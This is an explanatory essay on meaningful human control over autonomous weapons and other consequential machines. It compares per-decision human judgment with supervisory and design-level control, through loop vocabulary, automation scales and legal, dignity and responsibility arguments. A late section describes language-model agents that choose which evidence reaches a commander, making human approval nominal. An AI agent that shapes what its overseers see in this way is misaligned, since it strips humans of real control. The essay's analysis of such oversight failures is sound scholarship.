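# Meaningful human control: a judgment on each decision, or standing readiness to intervene

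## What are the two requirements?

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should control what a machine does in substance and not only in form. The phrase entered public debate in 2013, in an argument about autonomous weapons, but the issue arises wherever a machine takes a consequential action. This means an action with serious effects on people, such as an attack, a refused welfare payment or an irreversible change to a computer system. Both sides of the dispute accept the principle but disagree about what satisfies it. Some hold that a person must judge each consequential action before it happens. Others hold that people can control a machine through how they design, limit and supervise it, even if nobody ever intervenes.

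An army can use a gun to defend a military base against incoming rockets. The gun's radar detects a rocket, and its computer calculates where the rocket is heading and when to fire. The army can operate the gun in three ways.

In the first arrangement, the gun does not fire until an operator gives the order. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case by Human Rights Watch for banning autonomous weapons, describes Israel's Iron Dome, which launches interceptor missiles, as working this way. The system sent a recommended response to an operator a split second after detecting a threat, and the operator had to decide at once. In the second, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics quoted in *Losing Humanity*, described the American C-RAM gun this way and said the operator had half a second to veto. A US Army publication, however,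 describes the operator of the same gun as certifying the target, so it can be hard to tell which arrangement applies even for a weapon in service. In the third, a commander decides beforehand what kind of object the gun may shoot at, in which sector and for how many hours, then switches it on and leaves.

Each arrangement relies on a different form of control:

- **Per-decision judgment**: a person considers the particular case and decides before the machine carries out each consequential action.
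- **Supervisory readiness**: a person monitors a system that acts by itself and is able to stop or redirect it in time, whether or not they ever do.
- **Design-level control**: people exercise control beforehand, through how they build, test, limit and authorise the system, and nobody needs to intervene while it runs.

In the first arrangement, no action happens without the operator's approval, while in the second, an action goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. But an operator can approve every action without judging any of them. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, use an example from Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light comes on.

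A system can have supervisory readiness without design-level control, or the reverse, though the two are often presented as a single alternative to per-decision judgment because both let the machine act without a person approving each action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law governing conduct in armed conflict, classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Somebody chose the mine's trigger and the place to lay it, but there may be nobody watching it afterward. Conversely, an attentive operator with a working off switch can be in charge of a system that its makers barely tested and its commander never limited.

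In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) distinguish controls on the weapon's parameters (types of target, duration, area, fail-safe mechanisms), controls on the environment (chiefly keeping civilians out of it), and controls through human–machine interaction, which let the user supervise and intervene. The first two belong mostly to design-level control and the last to supervisory readiness. Boulanin and colleagues want all three combined, and militaries already do this to a large extent. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene.

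The harder case is a system with good limits and no supervisor, and those who reject per-decision judgment are divided on it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* holds that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. Horowitz and Scharre disagree, at least for some weapons. They count a "fire and forget" missile as under effective control, even though nobody can recall it after launch, because trained operators understand how it will behave and what its limitations are.

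### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature uses an older vocabulary that describes a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *Losing Humanity* gives the definitions that many later writers borrowed. A weapon with a human *in the loop* can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A weapon with a human *on the loop* does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with the human *out of the loop* does so without any human input or interaction. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on the US Department of Defense's use of AI, still uses these three terms.

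The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are useful and correspond roughly to approval, veto and neither, but they can obscure how much control a person has. Human Rights Watch recognized from the start that a person may be on the loop in name while supervising so little that they are effectively out of it. It therefore counts such weapons as "fully autonomous", as well as those with no supervisor. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of the United States directive on autonomy in weapons and found that the directive's "autonomous weapon system" also covers systems under human supervision. People using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

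The meaning of "in the loop" is no more settled. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, observes that the label suggests an unambiguous degree of human control. The guide's own definition requires human input at every stage, which is more than a single command to fire. The guide adds a position "over the loop" for someone who has strategic oversight but no fine-grained control.

The vocabulary has two gaps that matter to this dispute. It describes a person's position relative to the loop but not whether that person has the time and information to think about the case, so the button-presser in Asaro's room counts as fully in the loop. It also puts every unsupervised system in one class. A gun that can fire only at rockets, over an empty field, for one hour, is out of the loop once its commander walks away, and so is a weapon that roams a city for a month. Anyone who believes in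 design-level control thinks the difference between these two weapons is most of what matters.

### Where supervisory control comes from

The idea of controlling a machine by watching it is older than the weapons debate and began with work on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could remotely operate these vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, the engineers did not know how to build machines that could do such work unaided. Steering every movement by hand was tedious and prone to error.

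The compromise was supervisory control, in which a person assigns a task to the machine and monitors it, and ideally the machine finishes without further help. To take a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator starts a stored routine, watches the arm turn the nut, and can stop it or take over the controls if something slips. The operator doesn't decide on each turn of the nut, yet no engineer would say that the arm was out of control.

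The same report contained a ten-level scale of automation, which other writers usually shorten. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. People now argue in diplomatic meetings about the step from approval to veto, which is a single level on this scale of engineering design options.

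Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table classified decision-making "for a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole activities involving teams of people and machines. The shortened versions omit this restriction, but the level assigned depends on what counts as a step. A commander who approves a mission in which a drone then picks its own targets is at level 5 if the whole mission is the step, and perhaps at level 10 if each shot is a step.

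### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a founder of the campaign against autonomous weapons, adapted this kind of scale to weapons. His *Staying in the loop* (2016) covers the subject at length. By then, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, had already been urging people to specify what a human was supposed to control. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, gives a short version with a verdict on each level. The last column of the table relates his levels to the three forms of control.

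| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Form of control available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Per-decision judgment |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Per-decision judgment |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Approval, with or without judgment |
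| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has restricted time to veto | Unacceptable | Supervisory readiness, if the time is long enough |
| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable | Design-level control at most |

Sharkey draws the line between levels 2 and 3, which is stricter than simply requiring a human in the loop. At level 3 nothing happens without human approval, but he still rejects it because people tend to accept what a computer proposes. He is wary even of level 2 when the program ranks its list of targets, since a hurried operator may just choose the one at the top.

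Those who accept supervisory readiness allow systems at level 4, but only if the supervisor has long enough to notice a fault and act on it. They need this condition because Sharkey's wording for level 4 limits the time to object, and a supervisor with only half a second could not realistically stop the system. Those who think design-level control can suffice alone also allow some systems at level 5, provided that people have set tight limits in advance. The scale gives them little help in identifying those systems, because it sorts weapons by what happens when a target comes up, regardless of what people decided beforehand.

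Sharkey calls all five "levels of human supervisory control", including the one at which a person does all the deliberating. Supervisory readiness is a narrower idea, closer to what the undersea engineers meant.

### How the phrase entered the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons control. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note had been less definite. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal requirements.

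In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 addressed the gap between the two statements. It argued that if setting parameters were enough, a promise of human control would exclude nothing, because no one imagines a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. It called that degree of control "clearly not sufficient" and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control *over individual attacks*, with an informed operator who takes a positive action to start each one. An informed approval at Sharkey's level 3 would seem to meet this requirement, so people who want a human decision on each attack do not all require the same degree of control. Article 36 also acknowledged that one attack may include several targets.

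The phrase spread quickly. In May 2014, delegations from 87 countries attended the first meeting of states on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Meaningful human control became a major theme there, and the Australian Army Research Centre names Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as strong supporters of requiring human control over individual attacks. Elsewhere, people tended to drop the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR warned that without them people could take the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that different actors were using its phrase in different ways.

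Horowitz and Scharre sorted users of the term into two schools. The first treats meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that the people using them can obey the existing laws of war, and it adds no new rule. The second school, which they call maximalist, considers those laws necessary but insufficient. It holds that a weapon that could comply with every existing rule should still be illegal if it fails a separate test of human control. Some maximalists add that this test was always implicit in the law, and that nobody had to state it while humans carried out every use of force.

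These schools disagree about why control matters and whether it needs a rule of its own, which is a separate question from whether it requires a judgment on each decision or readiness to intervene. A lawyer of the first school may conclude that existing law already demands a human judgment on every attack, and a maximalist may want a new treaty but be content for it to require strict limits and a supervisor. Horowitz and Scharre end their paper by leaving open whether control belongs with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or the people who design the weapon, and the dispute between judgment and readiness is closer to that question.

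### The two positions

Article 36 argues for human judgment on each decision, defining meaningful control as "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". Human Rights Watch (2016) likewise asks for control over individual attacks, not just over operations as a whole. Applied beyond weapons, the requirement is that a person looks at each case and decides it before a machine does something serious to someone. Being able to intervene is not enough, because a person who could have stepped in and did not may not have decided anything.

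The other position is that people control a machine if they determine how it acts. They can do that by choosing where, against what and for how long it operates, by testing it until they know its behaviour, and by keeping someone at hand who can stop it in time. If the machine then does what they intended, not having intervened doesn't mean they lacked control. On this view, human approval before every action is one means of control among several, and sometimes a poor one. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, argues in the ICRC blog's *Autonomous weapons* that control in real operations is spread over many people at many stages, so it makes little sense to look for it only at the moment of firing. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, looks for control in a weapon's development and in the planning of its use, and objects that requiring authorisation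 for each attack would cancel the advantage of autonomy. She also doubts that supervision alone amounts to meaningful control.

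## What is a human judgment on each action meant to secure?

People who want a human judgment on each consequential action give four main reasons. The law may require one. The person who suffers the action may have a right to one. Somebody has to be able to answer for what happened. And a person looking at the case may notice facts that nobody foresaw. Campaigners usually present these reasons together, but they support somewhat different rules, and an objection that defeats one reason may not defeat the others.

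Article 36's original demand, from 2013, had three elements: adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack. Heather Roff, who later developed the concept of meaningful human control with the group's head, Richard Moyes, lists them in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. The person in Asaro's room who fires whenever a light comes on takes a positive action but has no information. An operator with only a veto may be well informed, but the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

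None of the three elements requires the operator to think about the case. Thomas Nash (2014), then director of Article 36, stated such a requirement explicitly in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*. He told states that commanders must judge the legality of attacks case by case, and that obeying the rules of war was not enough, because the principles of humanity behind those rules require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". He wanted states to prohibit weapons that do not allow such reasoning and attacks carried out without it.

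The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro, Noel Sharkey and two colleagues founded in 2009, asked for more. According to Rebecca Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), it wanted the operator to have full awareness of the target area, to take an active mental part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and to have a means of aborting it quickly. The last condition is a form of readiness to intervene, so the committee wanted both kinds of control.

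Roff objects to people who take all this to mean that someone must pull the trigger for every shot. She points out that nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after releasing it, be it a stone from a sling or a nuclear missile. She thinks human control consists of the processes and rules that people set for using force. Still, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, hold that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and that a human must judge the legality of each attack. They acknowledge that the limits of a single attack are unsettled.

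### Law

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacks they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and to take precautions to spare civilians (precaution). The legal argument for a human judgment on each decision also assumes that applying these rules requires judging the facts of each case, and that the duty to apply them falls on people, not weapons. If both assumptions are true, a person has to make that judgment for each attack.

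In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Peter Asaro (2012) supports the first premise with the example of a civilian who joins the fighting and so loses protection from attack. Under the ICRC's guidance, the civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, must cause that harm directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. Someone applying these three tests has to work out what a stranger is doing and why. For instance, a person who uses violence in self-defence may not be taking part in the war.

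Proportionality is even harder. Christof Heyns (2017) notes in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that lawyers interpret it through notions such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. The value of a target also changes from moment to moment in a conflict, and Heyns doubts that a single algorithm could contain all the answers in advance.

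The second premise is less controversial than it may sound. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that its drafters expected humans to exercise judgment on each attack. The United States has been reluctant to adopt the phrase "meaningful human control", but Roff finds the same premise in its Law of War Manual, which says these obligations apply to persons, not weapons.

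The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would stop a weapon from doing anything that IHL prohibits. He thinks such weapons might comply with the law better than soldiers do. Asaro replies that IHL imposes a duty on combatants to consider the deaths their actions may cause, rather than prescribing a calculation, so a machine that reaches the same answer has not performed the duty for them.

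Someone can also accept both premises but dispute when the person has to judge. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon into an area where there are no civilians. Heyns opposes full autonomy, but he concedes that this commander has already made the decisions on distinction and proportionality by choosing the terrain. He also accepts that the legal test of proportionality applies to an attack as a whole, not to each engagement within it, and that commanders may target categories of people without identifying individuals.

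Facts change between the order and the strike. A family may drive into an empty area an hour after the commander assessed it. Heyns takes the duty of precaution to assume that somebody can decide on the spot and change the plan at the last minute. Such changes are a good reason to require a judgment recent enough to fit the facts. One judgment might be enough for a gun that shoots at rockets over an empty field for an hour, but a weapon that spends days in a town could require a great many.

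Crootof adds that human control should supplement existing protections for civilians and never undermine them. A rule that required approval even when approval led to more civilian deaths would fail this test. She also concludes that requiring timely approval for every action would be a dangerous impediment in cyber operations, where automated attacks and defences move faster than people can.

### Dignity

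According to the dignity argument, a machine could obey every rule of war and still wrong the people it kills. The argument's main premise is that killing or condemning someone is legitimate only if another person has considered whether to do it. A machine can classify people, but it cannot consider them the way another person can. So a person has to decide, however good the machine is at finding lawful targets.

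Asaro gives the strictest version of this conclusion. He argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case", however well the machine performs. He bases this on the right to due process, which he describes as the right to question the rules, to question whether they fit one's own circumstances, and to appeal to another human's understanding. If officials automate the decision, there is no one to appeal to. Asaro thinks similar arguments might apply to deportation, eviction and the denial of healthcare. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* gives a milder example, in which a hiring algorithm mischaracterises a job seeker who wants the dignified consideration that every applicant deserves.

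Heyns asks whether machines can target properly and, separately, whether they should have the power of life and death even if they can. He answers no to the second question. In earlier work on policing, which the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes, he called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force an "affront to human dignity".

One reason to have a person consider each target, even when a machine has already picked a lawful one, is the chance of mercy. Elke Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, draws on the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus's point that humans can feel pity even for an enemy. A soldier may decline to shoot someone the law allows them to shoot, while a machine that selects lawful targets has no such reason to hold back.

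The main difficulty for the dignity argument is that armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gun crew shelling a hillside does not know who is on it. Someone who lays a mine knows even less, since the victim may not come along for years. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes military AI as continuing a trend in which artillery, strategic bombing and long-range precision weapons each put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of modern warfare violates it just as autonomous weapons do, but if it requires less, an autonomous weapon might satisfy it too.

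Defenders of the argument can accept the point about mines. Asaro already lists mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons, and defenders can consistently condemn both. Artillery is a harder case because few of the people who want to ban autonomous weapons also want to ban howitzers. The best reply is probably that the gun crew and its commander decide, at a particular moment, to shell that hillside and to accept that the people on it will die. The shell does not select among those people, whereas a weapon that searches for people who match a profile kills one person and passes over another without any human having made that choice. Heyns warns that the weapon may then replace the warrior as the one who decides.

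This reply preserves the dignity argument but limits it to systems that sort people, including software that sorts benefit claimants or job applicants as well as weapons. The argument is then no reason to require approval before a gun fires at an incoming rocket, and it may not even cover every weapon aimed at people. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon against a particular convoy of soldiers, which it will reach within ten minutes, it is hard to see what the gun crew did that the commander has not.

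Amanda Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons but advises against resting the case on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends instead that campaigners put dignity first. According to *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, the particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control draw support from deontological arguments, which treat an act as wrong in itself whatever its results. Campaigners who drop dignity would therefore have to defend a strict rule on grounds that might no longer hold if the technology improved.

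*Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who do the killing as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint wears away. This version of the argument does not depend on whether anyone considered a particular victim, but it also applies to people who approve targets if they work through a long list every day.

### Responsibility

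When a weapon kills the wrong people, someone should have to answer for it. People can fairly answer only for what they controlled or could have foreseen. If an autonomous weapon picks a target that its operator neither chose nor could have predicted, blaming the operator would be unfair, and blaming the weapon would make no sense. On the responsibility argument, the way to prevent this is to have a person make each decision and so become answerable for it.

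The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in 2007, and Asaro cites him for the point about unfairness. Sparrow's later *Robots and respect* describes a range of meanings for "autonomy", from a weapon that can operate to a significant degree without direct human oversight to a moral agent with free will that is responsible for its own actions. A weapon that was a moral agent could itself be blamed. The problem arises with machines in between, which behave too unpredictably for their operators to be held responsible but cannot be held responsible themselves. The result is commonly called a "responsibility gap", the term Herman Veluwenkamp uses in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) for a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

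Heyns ties this to the right to life. He holds that a state violates that right by killing someone arbitrarily and also by failing to hold anyone accountable afterwards. Jailing or fining a robot would be futile. Spreading responsibility over everyone who helped build or use the weapon does not help either, since "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is".

But commanders already answer for acts they did not individually choose. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, an officer with effective control over subordinates is responsible for crimes of theirs that the officer failed to prevent or punish, even if the officer did not order the crimes or know about each one beforehand. Critics of Sparrow's argument can say that people who deploy autonomous weapons should similarly answer for the decision to deploy and for how well they supervised. Roff has compared autonomous weapons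 to the marine mammals that militaries use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly is guilty of dereliction of duty, even though the handler does not decide where it swims.

The comparison with commanders has weaknesses. Command responsibility requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, which may not be the case when a machine kills civilians by mistake. Roff and Moyes also report the view that a commander might at most be guilty of recklessness, and that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. The doctrine does not cover an officer without effective control, so a sufficiently unpredictable weapon would bring back the responsibility gap.

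A human decision on each action is not the only solution to these serious problems. States could extend the law on recklessness or strict liability, which Roff and Moyes suggest as possibilities, and could refuse to deploy weapons that their users cannot predict. Heyns himself accepts that people who exercise meaningful control "at the outer edges" of the decision can bear blame in proportion to that control. The responsibility argument requires an identifiable person who knew enough, and had enough power over the outcome, to be fairly held responsible for it.

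Requiring approval can even shift responsibility unfairly onto the operator. Crootof writes that a poorly informed operator who approves everything is a rubber stamp, and probably also a legal and moral scapegoat. The organisation can blame the person who signed off, even though that person had no real chance to decide otherwise. Asaro agrees that people bear less responsibility for decisions they make in a rush or without the relevant facts. He puts part of the blame on whoever designed a system that forces them to decide that way.

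### Unforeseen facts

The fourth argument is that people who write rules for a machine can provide only for situations they have thought of, and others keep arising, in war and elsewhere. A weapon programmed to attack armed men may come across a hunter, a police officer or a soldier who is trying to surrender. A person looking at the case can see that the rule does not fit it, but a machine following the rule cannot. So a person should look at each case before the machine acts.

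Asaro regards this as a permanent feature of law, which he calls incomplete by nature. Judges, juries and lawyers exist partly because someone must decide whether an abstract rule suits a concrete situation. He also quotes Paul Scharre, who warned in 2011 that even sophisticated algorithms can fail in situations outside their design limits because they lack common sense.

People deal badly with surprises too. Heyns gives the example of a soldier who meets a stranger, cannot tell whether the stranger is a fighter, and shoots out of fear. A robot has no life to protect, so it could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Over many encounters, this could save a large number of civilians. Whether a person is the better safeguard therefore depends on how well people and machines perform, and the answer may differ between tasks.

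Another objection has become much stronger since Asaro wrote. He assumed that autonomous systems must follow programs that engineers fix in advance, with very little ability to adapt. Jovana Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes how agents built on large language models differ. In older systems, engineers had to anticipate and code the conditions that would raise an alert, such as something crossing a perimeter. A commander can tell a language-model agent in the middle of an operation that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and ask it to work out which, even if nobody has written a rule about hostages or trucks. The agent might find that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, send another sensor to check, and explain its answer.

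Davidovic does not find this reassuring. The agent can handle the new case because it interprets the commander's request, divides it into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change. It also draws on its memory of earlier events, so it may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer. The commander may then be unable to tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake. Davidovic argues that neither the commander's intentions nor the developer's can adequately explain the result.

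This changes the complaint, which was originally that a machine would apply a rule where it did not fit. The concern now is that a machine may handle the unexpected competently, but in a way that no human decided on. A better machine would not resolve this concern, because it is about authority and responsibility.

Even in its original form, the fourth argument does not clearly favour approval over supervision. If most cases are routine, a person needs to see only the strange ones, but it is hard to know which those are. If the machine decides when to consult a human, as Davidovic says language-model agents can, it may not refer the strange cases it fails to recognise. Per-decision judgment avoids this problem by putting every case before a person, but it helps only if that person is still paying attention when a strange one arrives.

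### If the machine made fewer mistakes

Heyns considers what would follow if autonomous weapons surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. Davidovic's account of the purposes of human control helps show which of the four arguments would still hold in that case. She names safety, the attribution of responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions, and argues that different purposes lead to different views on where in a process human judgment matters and what form it should take. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) therefore calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control.

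If the purpose is safety, humans should be involved wherever they improve results. Safety would be a reason to remove a human approver if tests showed that the machine harmed fewer civilians without one. The argument from unforeseen facts, at least in its original form, is also about safety, because someone was meant to look at each case to prevent mistakes.

Even a weapon with excellent results will sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone must answer for those deaths. But that person could be the commander who deployed the weapon, provided the commander understood what it was likely to do. If the rules of IHL exist only to produce certain outcomes, a machine that produces them satisfies their purpose. If the rules also impose a duty to deliberate, as Asaro believes, people must still deliberate, though the law may let them do so once for an attack that includes many shots.

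Dignity is the only rationale that requires a human judgment on each action however well the machine performs. Heyns accepts this and would prohibit full autonomy even where it would save lives. His position is demanding because, as he says himself, human compliance with IHL is "appallingly low", so there are real civilians whom better targeting would have saved. Roff makes the same point about existing weapons. She thinks it at best wrong-headed and at worst inhumane to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system because a human was involved somewhere.

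A defender of dignity can answer that we already refuse some efficient ways of saving lives. We would not convict people without a hearing, even if a statistical test produced fewer wrongful convictions than juries do. This comparison is more persuasive for courts and welfare offices than for battlefields, where soldiers may lawfully shoot enemies without hearing from them.

### Can the approver still judge?

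All four arguments assume that the person who approves an action can judge it. Schwarz doubts this for systems in which AI selects and presents the targets. She uses the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which requires people to see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee what may happen, and reach the decision by a process that is their own. She argues that working through an AI interface makes these conditions harder to meet in three ways.

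The first limit is cognitive. People can reason deliberately, but this is slow, and their quicker, automatic reasoning tends to ignore doubt and missing evidence. They are more likely to reason automatically when a computer presents a ready answer, and a well-known danger is that a reviewer will simply agree with the machine.

Schwarz calls the second limit epistemic because it concerns what the operator can know. In one experiment she describes, researchers trained a neural network to tell wolves from dogs, and it learned to rely on snow in the background. Someone who saw only the answer "wolf" would not have known that. An operator usually knows something about a human commander's training and prejudices, and can challenge an order that seems to reflect them, but may have no idea why a system has singled out a particular person.

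The third limit is time. Some automated defences finish their work within seconds. Schwarz argues that even when people have longer to decide, systems that predict threats and recommend responses create a sense of urgency that favours acting over deliberating.

These limits affect systems that keep a person in the loop. The US Army designed ATLAS, a targeting system for ground vehicles, to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. It shows the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. This arrangement is close to the second of Noel Sharkey's five levels, which he was willing to accept if the person really deliberated. Schwarz thinks the design works against deliberation. She fears that soldiers will gradually lose the moral skills the requirement relies on, because they will no longer practise them.

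Schwarz's argument is mostly philosophical, and it does not show how often operators fail to judge or whether training and better interfaces would help. It also applies to supervisors with a veto, who look at the same screens. She still sees value in meaningful human control as a legal concept that can slow the drive towards autonomy. Asaro anticipated part of her criticism when he wrote that including a human is necessary but not sufficient, and that the person must also have time, training and information. Anyone who accepts both points would have to ask for slower systems that do less of the selecting, and so give up much of what militaries want from AI.

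Davidovic raises a problem that more time to deliberate would not solve. She imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video proving the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor considers the evidence in good faith and charges an innocent person. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. Davidovic thinks a commander is in the same position when an AI agent has decided which sensor readings and reports to pass on. The commander may deliberate for an hour and still not be judging the facts that determined the target.

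Davidovic thinks human judgment has to be part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred. A signature at the end does not achieve this if the agent has already settled the question, and she calls such human involvement "window dressing". She doubts that states will ban such agents. She recommends that they rely less on human judgment where it has no real effect, and put more effort into testing, into guardrails that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, and into limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome.

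## How can a person control what they never intervene in?

A person may be able to control an action without doing anything to it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard example in "The Problem of Action" (1978). A driver is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and he never touches the wheel or the brake because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively.

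Frankfurt wanted to know what separates an action from a mere bodily movement. The usual answer, which Donald Davidson had made popular, was that an action has the right kind of mental cause, such as a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* uses one of Davidson's own cases against this answer. A climber intends to loosen his hold on the rope, which would kill his companion. The thought makes him so nervous that he loses his grip. His intention caused the fall, but it seems wrong to say that he let go intentionally, because he had lost control of his hands. On Frankfurt's account, a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens, whatever caused it.

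Alfred Mele objected that the driver could not be satisfied with the car's course unless he had some desire or intention about it, and that this desire or intention may be what causes him to coast. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home. He leaves the car alone because coasting happens to serve that aim, and he would intervene if something threatened it.

This disagreement affects what a supervisor has to do. If Mele is right, letting an action go ahead involves some attitude to that particular action, so a supervisor who has not noticed the action is not controlling it. If Di Nucci is right, someone supervising a defensive gun needs only a general aim, such as keeping rockets off the base, and readiness to step in when the gun stops serving that aim. Supervisory readiness fits Di Nucci's version better. But Frankfurt's driver is watching the road, and a supervisor who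 has stopped watching could not tell when the aim was in danger.

### Guidance control and virtual control

Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for something slightly different in their theory of moral responsibility, which Schwarz applied to AI targeting. They hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons and was their own. A process is responsive if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that he ought to go out, but be unable to leave the house. His phobia makes the process unresponsive, so he has an excuse for staying inside.

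A coin toss illustrates the requirement that the process be one's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result is random and cannot blame the coin for it. They adopted that way of deciding, so others may hold them to the outcome. People who act under brainwashing or subliminal persuasion have not adopted the process that leads them to act in this way.

Guidance control in this sense does not require anyone to be able to step in. Fischer and Ravizza imagine alternative situations only to test how sensitive the actual process is, without assuming that the person could bring them about. Nobody can influence a coin once it is in the air, but the person who tossed it is still answerable. So their theory is more useful than Frankfurt's to someone who thinks people can exercise all their control beforehand.

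Philip Pettit's idea of "virtual control" covers both supervisory readiness and design-level control. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, explains it with Pettit's example of a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts do not push the ball and may never touch it, but they would keep it on course if it strayed. Pettit also compares virtual control to a co-pilot who is ready to take over, and to a heating system that comes on only when the temperature is far from its target. The co-pilot has supervisory readiness, because a person notices trouble and decides what to do, while the posts are design-level control, because they are objects that somebody put in place earlier.

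Pettit developed the idea to explain social behaviour. He thinks people mostly follow custom, while self-interest remains in the background and guides them only when custom goes too far against their interests. Hindriks objects that in Pettit's own examples self-interest seems to influence people all along. A golfer who reconsiders her club membership when the fees rise probably compared fees before she joined. Similarly, when a machine runs smoothly, an observer cannot easily tell whether its supervisor is standing by, is quietly steering it, or would be no help in an emergency.

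Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still under the master's control, because the slave can act freely only for as long as the master wishes. Pettit is criticizing domination, but his point also supports the claim that power can matter when nobody uses it. A supervisor needs more than this kind of power. A master who lives abroad and hears no news of the estate still dominates the people on it, but cannot prevent any particular thing that happens there.

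### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory to machines. They treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act, and argue that this process must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing, for people to remain in control.

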